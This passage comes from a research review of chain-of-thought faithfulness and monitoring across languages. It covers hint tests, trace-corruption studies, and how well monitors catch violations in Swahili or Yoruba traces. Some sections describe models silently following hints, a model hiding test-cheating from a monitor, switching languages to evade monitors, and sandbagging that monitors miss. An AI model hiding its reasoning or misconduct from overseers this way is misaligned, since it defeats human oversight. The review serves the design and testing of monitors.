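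The four models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They are chat models that the team prompted to think step by step, not reasoning models in the sense used so far. The questions in other languages came from an existing professional translation of the MMLU exam. The team also translated its own prompts, so the prompt, reasoning and answer languages all changed at once.

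They damaged the traces in four ways:

- keeping only the first third
- replacing every character with a dot
- replacing one word with its opposite
- rewriting the first three quarters and letting the model finish

Their main measure is how far the damage lowers the model's confidence in its original answer:

Δ log *p* = log *z* − log *z*′

where *z* is the probability of the answer with the original trace and *z*′ is its probability with the damaged one. If the probability falls from 99% to 90%, the drop is about 0.10. If it falls from 99% to 30%, the drop is about 1.19. A measure based only on changed answers would miss the smaller fall.

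They then fitted a line to these drops against the logarithm of each language's token count. A negative slope means that models depend more on their traces in languages with fewer tokens.

| Damage to the trace | Slope, knowledge questions | Slope, reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | −0.08 | +0.24 |
| Dots | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| One word reversed | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Rewritten | −0.22 | −0.03 |

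On knowledge questions, the slope was significantly negative for every kind of damage except keeping only the first third, but on reasoning questions no slope was significantly negative. English and Yoruba are 7.82 steps apart on the scale, so a slope of −0.16 predicts that reversing one word will lower the log-probability by about 1.3 more in Yoruba than in English. The actual difference was 1.2.

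Reversing one word lowered the answer's log-probability by more than 0.01 on 4% of knowledge questions in English and 35% in Yoruba. A fall in probability from 99% to 98% meets that threshold, and most of these answers probably stayed the same. In world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the share of answers that changed rose from 2% in English to about 10% in Yoruba.

Comparing individual questions supports the pattern. Among knowledge questions that a model answered in the required form in both languages, the reversed word changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. For reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

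### Why knowledge questions differ

The team's explanation, the Reliance Hypothesis, is that a model relies on its trace when it can't recall the answer. When asked in English which religion a festival belongs to, the model may recall the answer before it writes anything, so a wrong word in the trace has little effect. In Yoruba, it may not recall the answer, and then it follows the trace even if the trace is wrong. The model has to work out an algebra problem in any language, so the language makes less difference.

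This could also help explain the mathematics results above. A large model may be able to solve school problems in English without much written working, so a false number in the trace would conflict with an answer it already has. In Swahili, the model may have no other answer to use.

If the hypothesis is right, the trace should affect more answers in lower-resource languages, but not necessarily affect each one more. Resck and colleagues found this pattern for the reversed word. On knowledge questions, more answers shifted as language resources fell, but the average shift didn't change significantly in size.

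The model's confidence in its answer explains part of the trend. Adding it to the analysis removed 87% of the slope for the reversed word on knowledge questions. But confidence falls with resource level at almost the same rate for both kinds of question, so it can't explain why the two kinds differ.

Confidence also predicts dependence on the trace only when averaged over a whole language. Across the eight languages, lower average confidence went with much greater dependence on the trace (a correlation of −0.97). Within each language, the correlation was about zero, so a low-confidence answer in Yoruba, for example, was no more likely to depend on its trace than a high-confidence one.

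### How far to trust the 35%

The main weakness is that many of the Yoruba outputs are missing. An output was valid only if it contained some reasoning and put the letter of the answer in a box, as the prompt required.

| Language | Valid, all models | Aya | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Accuracy of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 99% | 90% | 98% | 100% | 67% |
| Bengali | 77% | 64% | 59% | 90% | 97% | 44% |
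| Swahili | 60% | 6% | 73% | 85% | 76% | 42% |
| Yoruba | 35% | 4% | 13% | 53% | 69% | 31% |

Format compliance fell sharply, from 97% to 35%, but the drop can't show which of the three languages caused it. Because of this drop, the Yoruba results come mostly from two models and from the questions they answered in the right format. Without Aya and Llama, the slope on knowledge questions shrinks from −0.16 to −0.06. That slope is still significant, but the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions is no longer significant.

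Low accuracy is also a problem. The models got 31% of the questions right in Yoruba, and guessing gets 25%. Almost any change to the text may sway a model that is close to guessing, even if the model isn't following the argument. When the team kept only correct answers, the knowledge slope halved to −0.08 and was no longer significant.

The damage also differed across languages. Another model, asked to replace a single word in each trace, did so in 67% of English traces but only about half of the Bengali and Swahili ones. Some of its Swahili edits rewrote or cut off much of the trace. The dots avoid this problem because they need no editing model. With them, the gap between knowledge and reasoning questions was significant in 19 of 21 checks.

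I therefore think the direction of the result is fairly well supported for small chat models, but its size is a rough estimate. Larger models have more knowledge in Swahili and Yoruba, so their dependence on the trace may rise less. The trend wasn't universal even among these four models. On the main measure, Qwen's reliance on its trace for knowledge questions barely rose as language resources fell.

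### Does the trace admit to using a hint?

A hint test starts with a question that the model has already answered. The experimenter asks the question again with a hint pointing to a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the trace must mention the hint to pass. The experimenter leaves out cases where the model doesn't switch, since there is no influence for the trace to mention.

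How often traces acknowledge hints varies widely, even in English. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 English questions with six kinds of hint. Among the answers that changed because of a hint, the share of traces that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also varied by kind of hint, and was only 35.5% across models for hints that appealed to consistency.

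Such a percentage is a share of the runs in which the hint changed the answer, not of all hinted runs. The 12 models, 498 questions and six hints make 35,856 hinted runs, and the hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them, or about 29%. A model that changed its answer at that rate and failed to mention the hint in 40% of those cases would leave the hint's influence unmentioned in about 11% of all hinted runs.

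There is much less evidence from other languages. Resck and colleagues cite a May 2026 paper by Onyame and others, which found that almost no traces in typologically diverse languages mentioned adversarial hints. Resck and colleagues point out that this result is compatible with their own, seemingly opposite finding, because a trace can determine the answer without mentioning the hint.

### Matching a hint by chance

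A high rate of unmentioned hints in a lower-resource language can also come from how a study counts them. Models make more mistakes in these languages, so they will more often pick the hinted wrong option by accident. The study may then count a trace as omitting the hint even though the hint didn't affect the answer.

The table gives an invented example with 1,000 four-option questions in each of two languages, each with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The accuracy figures come from the valid outputs in the Reliance Hypothesis study, and wrong answers are assumed to spread evenly over the three wrong options. In each language, the hint sways 100 answers, and half of the traces for those answers mention its influence.

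| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 67% | 31% |
| Chance of picking the hinted option anyway | 11% | 23% |
| Answers the hint swayed | 100 | 100 |
| Other answers that match the hint | 99 | 207 |
| Traces that mention the hint | 50 | 50 |
| Hinted answers with no mention | 149 of 199 (75%) | 257 of 307 (84%) |

When the hint influences the model's answer, the model fails to mention it 50% of the time in both languages. A study that counted every answer matching the hint as influenced by it would overstate this rate in English, and overstate it even more in Yoruba.

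Counting only answers that switched from another option to the hinted one removes many accidental matches. Some remain because a model that is unsure may change its answer when asked the same question again. A study can correct for these by measuring how often the model picks the hinted option without a hint and subtracting that rate.

### When a model has to work the hint out

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, subtract this baseline. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on English science questions from GPQA, keeping only questions that each model could usually answer correctly. Without this filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints about twice as often, presumably in part because it was guessing.

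The study replicates a 2025 experiment by Emmons and others on Google's Gemini models. They argued that a model can follow a simple hint silently, but if it has to calculate what the hint means, it may need to do the calculation in the trace, where a reader can see it.

A simple hint gives the answer in a tag next to the question, while a complex hint gives a rule for working it out. One of Dhoot's examples numbers the letters from A = 0 and then states that "the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4". X is 23 and D is 3, which makes 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

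With simple hints, all 11 models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than chance would predict. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess fell close to zero for most models. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, although its complex hint was a different type from the others'. Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but its traces almost always mentioned them.

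*Unspoken Hints* (2025), an earlier study of GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, similarly reports that both models mentioned hints given as equations far more often than hints given as plain answers.

These results don't show that models can't hide their use of a complex hint. A model may be less likely to follow a hint once it has to spell out the calculation. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out the working for hints they could have solved silently. They suspect this habit comes from training, in which case different training could remove it.

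Nobody has shown whether the same pattern holds when the trace is in Swahili. A model that is worse at calculating in Swahili without writing out the steps might have to write more of them down, which would make its use of complex hints easier to spot. But it might also fail to solve the hints, in which case a low rate of hidden use would reflect weak ability.

### Following a hint can be obedience

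The wording of a hint also affects what the test measures. Another of Dhoot's examples begins "Compute (381 × 350) mod 4" and adds that the result gives the position of the answer. Because this is a command in the user's prompt, a model that carries it out is partly doing what it was told, so the test measures instruction compliance as well as openness to influence.

This would complicate a comparison between languages. If a model followed such hints less often when reasoning in Swahili, it might be rejecting a bad suggestion or be worse at following instructions in general. A trace that doesn't acknowledge the hint is also less suspicious when the hint is an order, since models don't usually state that they are following the prompt. An experimenter could check by phrasing the same hint once as a command and once as a statement.

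A complex hint must also be solvable. If the (X + D) example left out the numbering of the letters, X and D would have no values. A model that chose C couldn't have done so by following the rule, and there would be no calculation to include in its trace. A study that counted such answers as hidden use of the hint would be misclassifying accidents or guesses about what the experimenter wanted.

### How a trace can carry a hint without naming it

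Suppose a model first answers A to a biology question. When the prompt adds that a professor favours B, the model writes a trace that gives biological reasons for B and never mentions the professor. The trace fails the hint test. But if the experimenter gives the model that trace with the original question and no hint, the model may still answer B, because the trace contains those reasons.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used this kind of swap to measure how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. Let *p*(prompt, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer. They compare two changes:

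direct effect = *p*(hinted prompt, original trace) − *p*(original prompt, original trace)

indirect effect = *p*(original prompt, hinted trace) − *p*(original prompt, original trace)

In the biology example, suppose the model gives B a probability of 5% with the original prompt and trace. Adding only the hint raises it to 20%, and swapping in only the new trace raises it to 60%. The direct effect is 15 points and the indirect effect is 55, so the hint affects the answer mainly through the trace, even though the trace doesn't mention the professor.

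In tests of three small chat models on English questions, at least 80% of the traces that accompanied a switched answer didn't mention the hint. Yet with the professor hint, traces that left it out still had a statistically significant indirect effect in every combination of model and dataset. The size of this effect varied considerably, and the direct effect was sometimes larger.

Results for larger models were more mixed. The indirect effect was again significant in several tests of Llama-3.3-70B and of Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. But when the hint was in the question's metadata, Qwen3-32B's traces made the hinted answer less likely.

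Zaman and Srivastava argue that many traces which fail the hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They tested this by sampling each response many times. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. For the other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference in the small models, so incompleteness can't explain every omission. Their automated judge found only 31% of the mentions that people found, but the conclusions held when they repeated some of the tests on traces containing none of the hint's words.

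Calling the trace incomplete doesn't make it safe to rely on. Someone who read the biology trace would think the biology had persuaded the model, and wouldn't know that a professor's opinion had started it off. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that traces aren't enough to explain a model's behaviour without further checks, although they support using them for monitoring. Both papers recommend testing whether a trace affects the answer, so they disagree less than their titles suggest.

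### What if only the trace is in Swahili?

All the damage tests in this section changed the language of both the question and the trace. This matters for the Reliance Hypothesis, which depends on what the model can recall. If only the trace is in Swahili, the model may still recall the answer from the English question. It could then ignore a damaged Swahili trace just as it ignores a damaged English one, and switching the trace to Swahili would make it harder to read but no more informative.

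An experimenter could test this by keeping the questions and hints in English and using a prefill to set the trace to English or Swahili. Reversing a word in each trace would show how much the answer depends on the trace. Putting traces written with the hint into prompts without it would show how much of the hint's influence the traces carry, and a Swahili speaker could check whether the Swahili traces mention the hint. The same design would work with an instruction in place of the hint, such as a ban on using a certain word in the answer. That would show whether an instruction that a Swahili trace doesn't mention still affects the answer.

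## How does the language of a trace affect monitoring?

Even a trace that shows what led to an answer is useful only if its reader understands it. The reader is often a program called a chain-of-thought monitor, which checks the trace, sometimes along with the prompt and the model's actions, and flags anything suspicious. A developer can then look more closely at the response, block it, or replace it with a safer one.

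*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, gives two reasons why traces may be worth reading. First, a model has to write down its steps on hard tasks. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes, so a long enough chain of steps must pass through the trace. Second, models tend to write down their reasoning on easier tasks too. One of the paper's examples of a revealing trace is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which also describes a breach of the instruction hierarchy.

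Neither reason requires the trace to be in English. A model that solves a hard problem in Swahili needs its trace as working memory just as much as one that reasons in English. Korbak and colleagues mention language only when they warn that traces could drift from "legible English" if training rewards just final answers.

### Informative to whom?

For monitoring to work, the trace has to contain the relevant information and the monitor has to understand its language. The user may also want to read the trace. A trace can meet one of these needs without meeting the others.

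It is possible to measure how informative a trace is without anyone reading it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, sample several traces for the same prompt and compare how probable the model's output is after its own trace with how probable it is on average after all of them:

score = [log *p*(output | prompt, own trace) − log(average *p*(output | prompt, each trace))] ÷ output length

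Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 80% after its own trace and 20% on average across traces. The score is log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39. If every trace made the answer equally likely, the score would be zero. A trace in Swahili, or in a private code that no human understands, can score as high as one in English. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty that discourages the model from giving its traces new meanings.

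They used this score to retrain a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. The share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while the false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

Readability needs a different test, such as the one in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). A language model rates each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether the user can follow it unaided) and for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Anwar and colleagues combine the two ratings by taking the square root of their product. The table applies that formula to three examples from Emmons and colleagues' rubric, all of which answer an English question about the longest side of a triangle.

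| Trace | Legibility | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working in English | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Full working in German | 0 | 4 | 0.0 |
| English, but only the last step | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |

The German trace ranks last, below the short English one, even though all of it can be translated and the steps missing from the English trace can't be recovered.

The German trace gets 0 for legibility because the rubric assumes that the person checking the trace wrote the prompt. The score therefore measures what the user can read, which may be very different from what the monitor can read. For a Swahili question, an English trace would score 0 even though almost any monitor could read it, and a clear Swahili trace would score 4 even if the monitor knew little Swahili.

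Emmons and colleagues treat human readability as a lower bound on monitorability in general. The bound holds if the monitor reads the trace's language at least as well as the user does, which is a safe assumption for English but not for Yoruba.

### No test of one monitor in several languages

Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, which is to give one monitor the same traces in several languages and count how many problems it catches in each.

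Indirect evidence suggests that the monitor's size would matter. Korbak and colleagues note that earlier work mostly used less capable models as monitors, and weaker models' performance tends to drop the most outside English. In Jayakumar and colleagues' tests in Indian languages, for example, performance dropped far more for Llama-3.1-8B than for Gemini 3 Pro. A small monitor that works well in English could therefore do badly in Telugu, while a frontier model might do almost as well in both.

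A monitor that understands the language of a trace may still misjudge the reasoning. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) measures 16 features of mathematical traces in 10 languages. Most of the features were associated with correct answers, but the strength of the association varied considerably between languages and reversed in some. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that models backtrack less often when they reason in the question's language than when they reason in English. A monitor that has learned from English traces to expect some backtracking in careful reasoning could therefore mistake an ordinary Hindi trace for a careless one.

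Training can also produce habits that mislead a monitor. For example, most of the Japanese model's traces opened with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. A monitor might interpret this question as caution or as a sign that the request was dangerous, when it is probably neither.

### What the laboratories have said since

Shah and Farquhar wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that they thought their team at Google DeepMind had made other researchers less inclined to dismiss traces as "often unfaithful". Shah was a senior author of the monitorability paper. Reports on newer models have been less encouraging.

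OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests in which a monitor sees only the model's trace, only its actions, or both. The monitor generally did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol when it saw only the trace, mainly because Astra writes shorter traces that leave out the evidence. It did better on Astra when it saw only the actions.

Astra is also much better at following instructions about its trace, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed 60.9% of these instructions, while GPT-5.6 Sol followed 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. So the poor control that Kwon and colleagues found in 2025 no longer applies to every leading model.

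Compliance with instructions about the trace conflicts with monitoring. OpenAI considers poor control over the trace desirable, because a model that can shape its trace on request may also be able to hide things in it. A model that obeys an instruction to think in Swahili shows the same kind of control. The system card doesn't list language among its examples of instructions, so it gives no direct evidence of how well Astra would obey an instruction to think in a particular language.

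The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before its release and found the model's traces generally understandable but compressed, with more phrases of unclear meaning than in earlier models. Google DeepMind reported in October that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's past models, though its traces were still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Davies and Bearman (2026) quote this in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an audit of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about monitoring.

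According to the audit, all three companies report on legibility but define and measure it differently. Davies and Bearman propose a common standard, an average legibility rating for each type of task. They don't ask for a breakdown by language, so a company could meet the standard using only English prompts. OpenAI breaks down its monitoring results for Astra by trace length, task and reasoning effort, but not by the language of the prompt or the trace. In discussing legibility, the laboratories seem mostly worried about strange or compressed English, and the audit mentions no monitor results for other languages.

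### When traces mix languages

A monitor may also have to read traces that change language partway through. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied when this happens. They used logic puzzles in six languages, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and exam questions from 18 subjects in 15 languages. They ran a language detector on every line of each trace and calculated the entropy of the result:

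entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of lines in each language. If every line is in one language, the entropy is 0. If half are in English, 30% in Chinese and 20% in French, it is about 1.03 (with natural logarithms). The table shows results for the puzzles. Each distilled model appears above the model it was trained from.

| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic | Hindi | French |
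|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that language mixing is most common when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. This holds for the two distilled models here, but DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages less on Arabic and Japanese puzzles than on Chinese ones. French has plenty of training text yet had some of the highest mixing figures, so a shortage of text isn't the main cause. However, none of the six puzzle languages has as little text as Swahili.

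The entropy doesn't show how often models switch languages. A trace written entirely in English scores 0 even if the question was in Hindi, because the trace doesn't mix languages. The team also averaged the language shares over all traces before calculating the entropy, so a model that writes half its traces in Hindi and half in English gets the same score as one that alternates between the two within every trace, even though the two pose very different problems for a monitor.

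Models mixed languages more on harder questions. The distilled Llama model's entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.32 on high-school and 0.39 on college mathematics. Models also mixed more in science and technical subjects than in the humanities, though formulas may account for part of the difference, since a detector can't easily assign a language to a line of symbols. Distillation increased mixing too, probably because the training examples were mostly in English and Chinese.

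To test how language affects accuracy, the team blocked every token outside a chosen script while the model wrote its trace. On Hindi puzzles, restricting the trace to the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by a relative 44% to 115%, depending on the model. Models also solved Arabic and Japanese puzzles more accurately in Latin or Chinese script, and the question's own script gave the lowest accuracy in all three languages. For English, French and Chinese puzzles, the question's own script gave about the same accuracy as no restriction, and switching from Latin to Chinese script, or the reverse, lowered accuracy.

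The experiment can't show which language helped, because text in Latin script could be English, French or romanized Hindi.

### Is a switch a warning sign?

Emmons and colleagues argue that a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language as an anomaly. They acknowledge that this may not suit translation tasks, or models that mostly reason in one language whatever the question.

That second exception covers many models, since most reason in English or Chinese by default. The trace's language also seems to reflect how the model works internally. Wang and colleagues decoded the inner layers of three distilled models as they worked on Hindi and Arabic puzzles. As the puzzles got harder, the mix of scripts inside the model and the mix in the trace changed together, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.996. Each correlation is based on only seven levels of difficulty, however.

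Mixing languages may even help a model reason. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes English–Chinese mixing to reinforcement learning with checkable answers and reports that models did significantly worse when forced to use one language. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) reports that more mixing had no significant effect on accuracy, but that traces with sudden bursts of switching tended to do worse, so a burst may be a sign of confusion.

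So most switches are probably an ordinary effect of training, and whether one is worth flagging depends on how common they are. Suppose 1 trace in 1,000 hides misconduct, and half of those traces switch language. The table shows the chance that a trace that switches is hiding misconduct, for different rates of switching in ordinary traces.

| Ordinary traces that switch | Switching traces that hide misconduct |
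|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 33% |

An alarm for language mixing could be useful for English questions, where models hardly ever mix languages, but useless for French or Hindi ones. A monitor should therefore compare a trace with what is normal for that model, language and level of difficulty. If the user or developer told the model which language to reason in, a model that switches to another has failed to comply, whatever the cause.

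Switching languages can hide reasoning from a monitor that can't read the new language, even if the model didn't switch for that purpose. A model with Astra's control over its trace might also be able to switch deliberately to evade a monitor. An easy test would be to tell a model to evade a monitor and check whether it changes language.

### The case for English traces

English is usually the better choice if a program monitors the trace. Ordinary models reason more accurately in English than in languages like Swahili, and the gap is wide on hard problems. The developer can also use one monitor for every user and test it thoroughly in one language.

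The main drawback of English traces is that users who don't read English well can't check them or notice that the model misread their question. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* also describes errors that arise because a model first translates a question into English. A developer could show users a translation of the trace, but users would then be checking the translator's work as well as the model's.

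Kirouane and Petrocheilos argue that when a model is meant for Greek speakers, the trace is the product, and an English trace that users can't read is a defect. Most developers take the opposite view.

### The case for the user's language

The strongest argument for traces in the user's language is that more people can check them. A Kenyan regulator or a Greek teacher may notice a problem that a program misses, especially one that depends on local knowledge. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* concludes that Japanese traces don't currently make a model more capable, and that one of their main benefits could be letting Japanese speakers read and audit them directly.

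Readable traces can still mislead. For example, the second model in that study learned to call tools from Japanese traces that led up to answers the developer had supplied, with no mention that the answers were supplied. Training on these traces may have taught the model to leave out what really led to an answer.

Another problem is that many traces in other languages come from English. *Building Multilingual Bridges* trained its model on translated English traces, and warns that these keep the English way of breaking down a problem and may not match how speakers of other languages would reason. The paper measured whether traces were in the right language, but no human judged their quality. Its test prompts also told the model to think in the language of the prompt, and the model may revert to English without that instruction.

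Rewarding a model for using a particular language could also weaken monitoring. Korbak and colleagues warn that training which directly shapes the trace, for example by rewarding a certain style, may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. A language-consistency reward is training of this kind. It is probably less risky than penalising suspicious content, because it puts no direct pressure on a model to hide bad intentions, but nobody seems to have measured whether it makes traces less faithful.

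Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show traces to users. Users who see the traces could report problems, but developers might then come under pressure to train the traces to look safe.

For now, English is the safer default when an automated monitor is the main safeguard, because monitors' performance in most other languages is unknown. When the main safeguard is review by people who don't read English, a trace in their language may be worth some loss of accuracy. A developer who wants both kinds of oversight could let the model reason in the user's language and give the monitor both the original trace and a translation.

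### Testing a monitor in each language

Developers whose models serve several languages can start by recording the language of each trace. After removing code and formulas, they can run a language detector on each line to measure each language's share of the trace and count the switches between languages. The log should also include the languages of the prompt and the answer, and any language the model was told to use. Short lines need an "unknown" label, and Japanese needs particular care because it shares many characters with Chinese.

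The next step is to score compliance separately for each trace language, grouping the runs both by the language the developer requested and by the language the model used. Grouping only by the language used would make compliance in Swahili look better than it is, because models often switch back to English on the hardest questions.

The monitor needs separate scores too. In this invented example, a monitor checks for traces that plan to break an instruction.

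| Trace language | Violations | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 190 | 171 | 90% |
| Swahili | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Both | 200 | 175 | 87.5% |

The overall figure looks good because nearly all the traces are in English. The Swahili figure is also very uncertain because it is based on only 10 violations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 69%. With 100 violations and the same 40% caught, the interval would be 31% to 50%. Since real violations are rare, the developer will have to create test cases, for example by telling a model to break a rule and then removing that request before the monitor reads the trace, as OpenAI does in its sabotage tests.

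Matched traces can show why a monitor misses more in Swahili. The developer takes 100 English traces with known violations, has a person translate them into Swahili, and gives the same monitor both sets. A machine translation of the Swahili set back into English shows whether translation would help. The developer then adds 100 violations that the model itself wrote in Swahili. The results might look like this:

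| What the monitor reads | Violations caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| English traces | 90 |
| The same traces in Swahili | 70 |
| The Swahili versions, machine-translated into English | 85 |
| Traces the model wrote in Swahili | 55 |

The translated traces contain the same steps, so the drop from 90 to 70 comes from the monitor's weaker Swahili, and machine translation recovers most of the loss. The further drop to 55 suggests that the model's own Swahili traces are less clear or less informative. However, those traces come from different runs, and a human translation may read better than anything the model would write. Each set also needs matching traces without violations, because a monitor that flags everything in Swahili would catch all 100.

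Some checks have to be run on the original trace rather than a translation. For example, a program checking whether the trace follows an instruction to avoid commas or a certain word needs the original text, because a translator may add or remove either one.

Until a monitor has passed such a test in a language, it should have access to the model's actions as well as its trace. Code and tool calls look much the same whatever language the model reasons in. In OpenAI's tests of sabotage in its own code, monitors with access to Astra's actions caught far more sabotage than those limited to its trace. Actions reveal less when a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI's general-purpose monitor caught almost none of this behavior on multiple-choice questions, even with the full record. Deliberate failure could be even harder to spot in Swahili, because a wrong answer is less surprising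 from a model that already makes more mistakes in that language.
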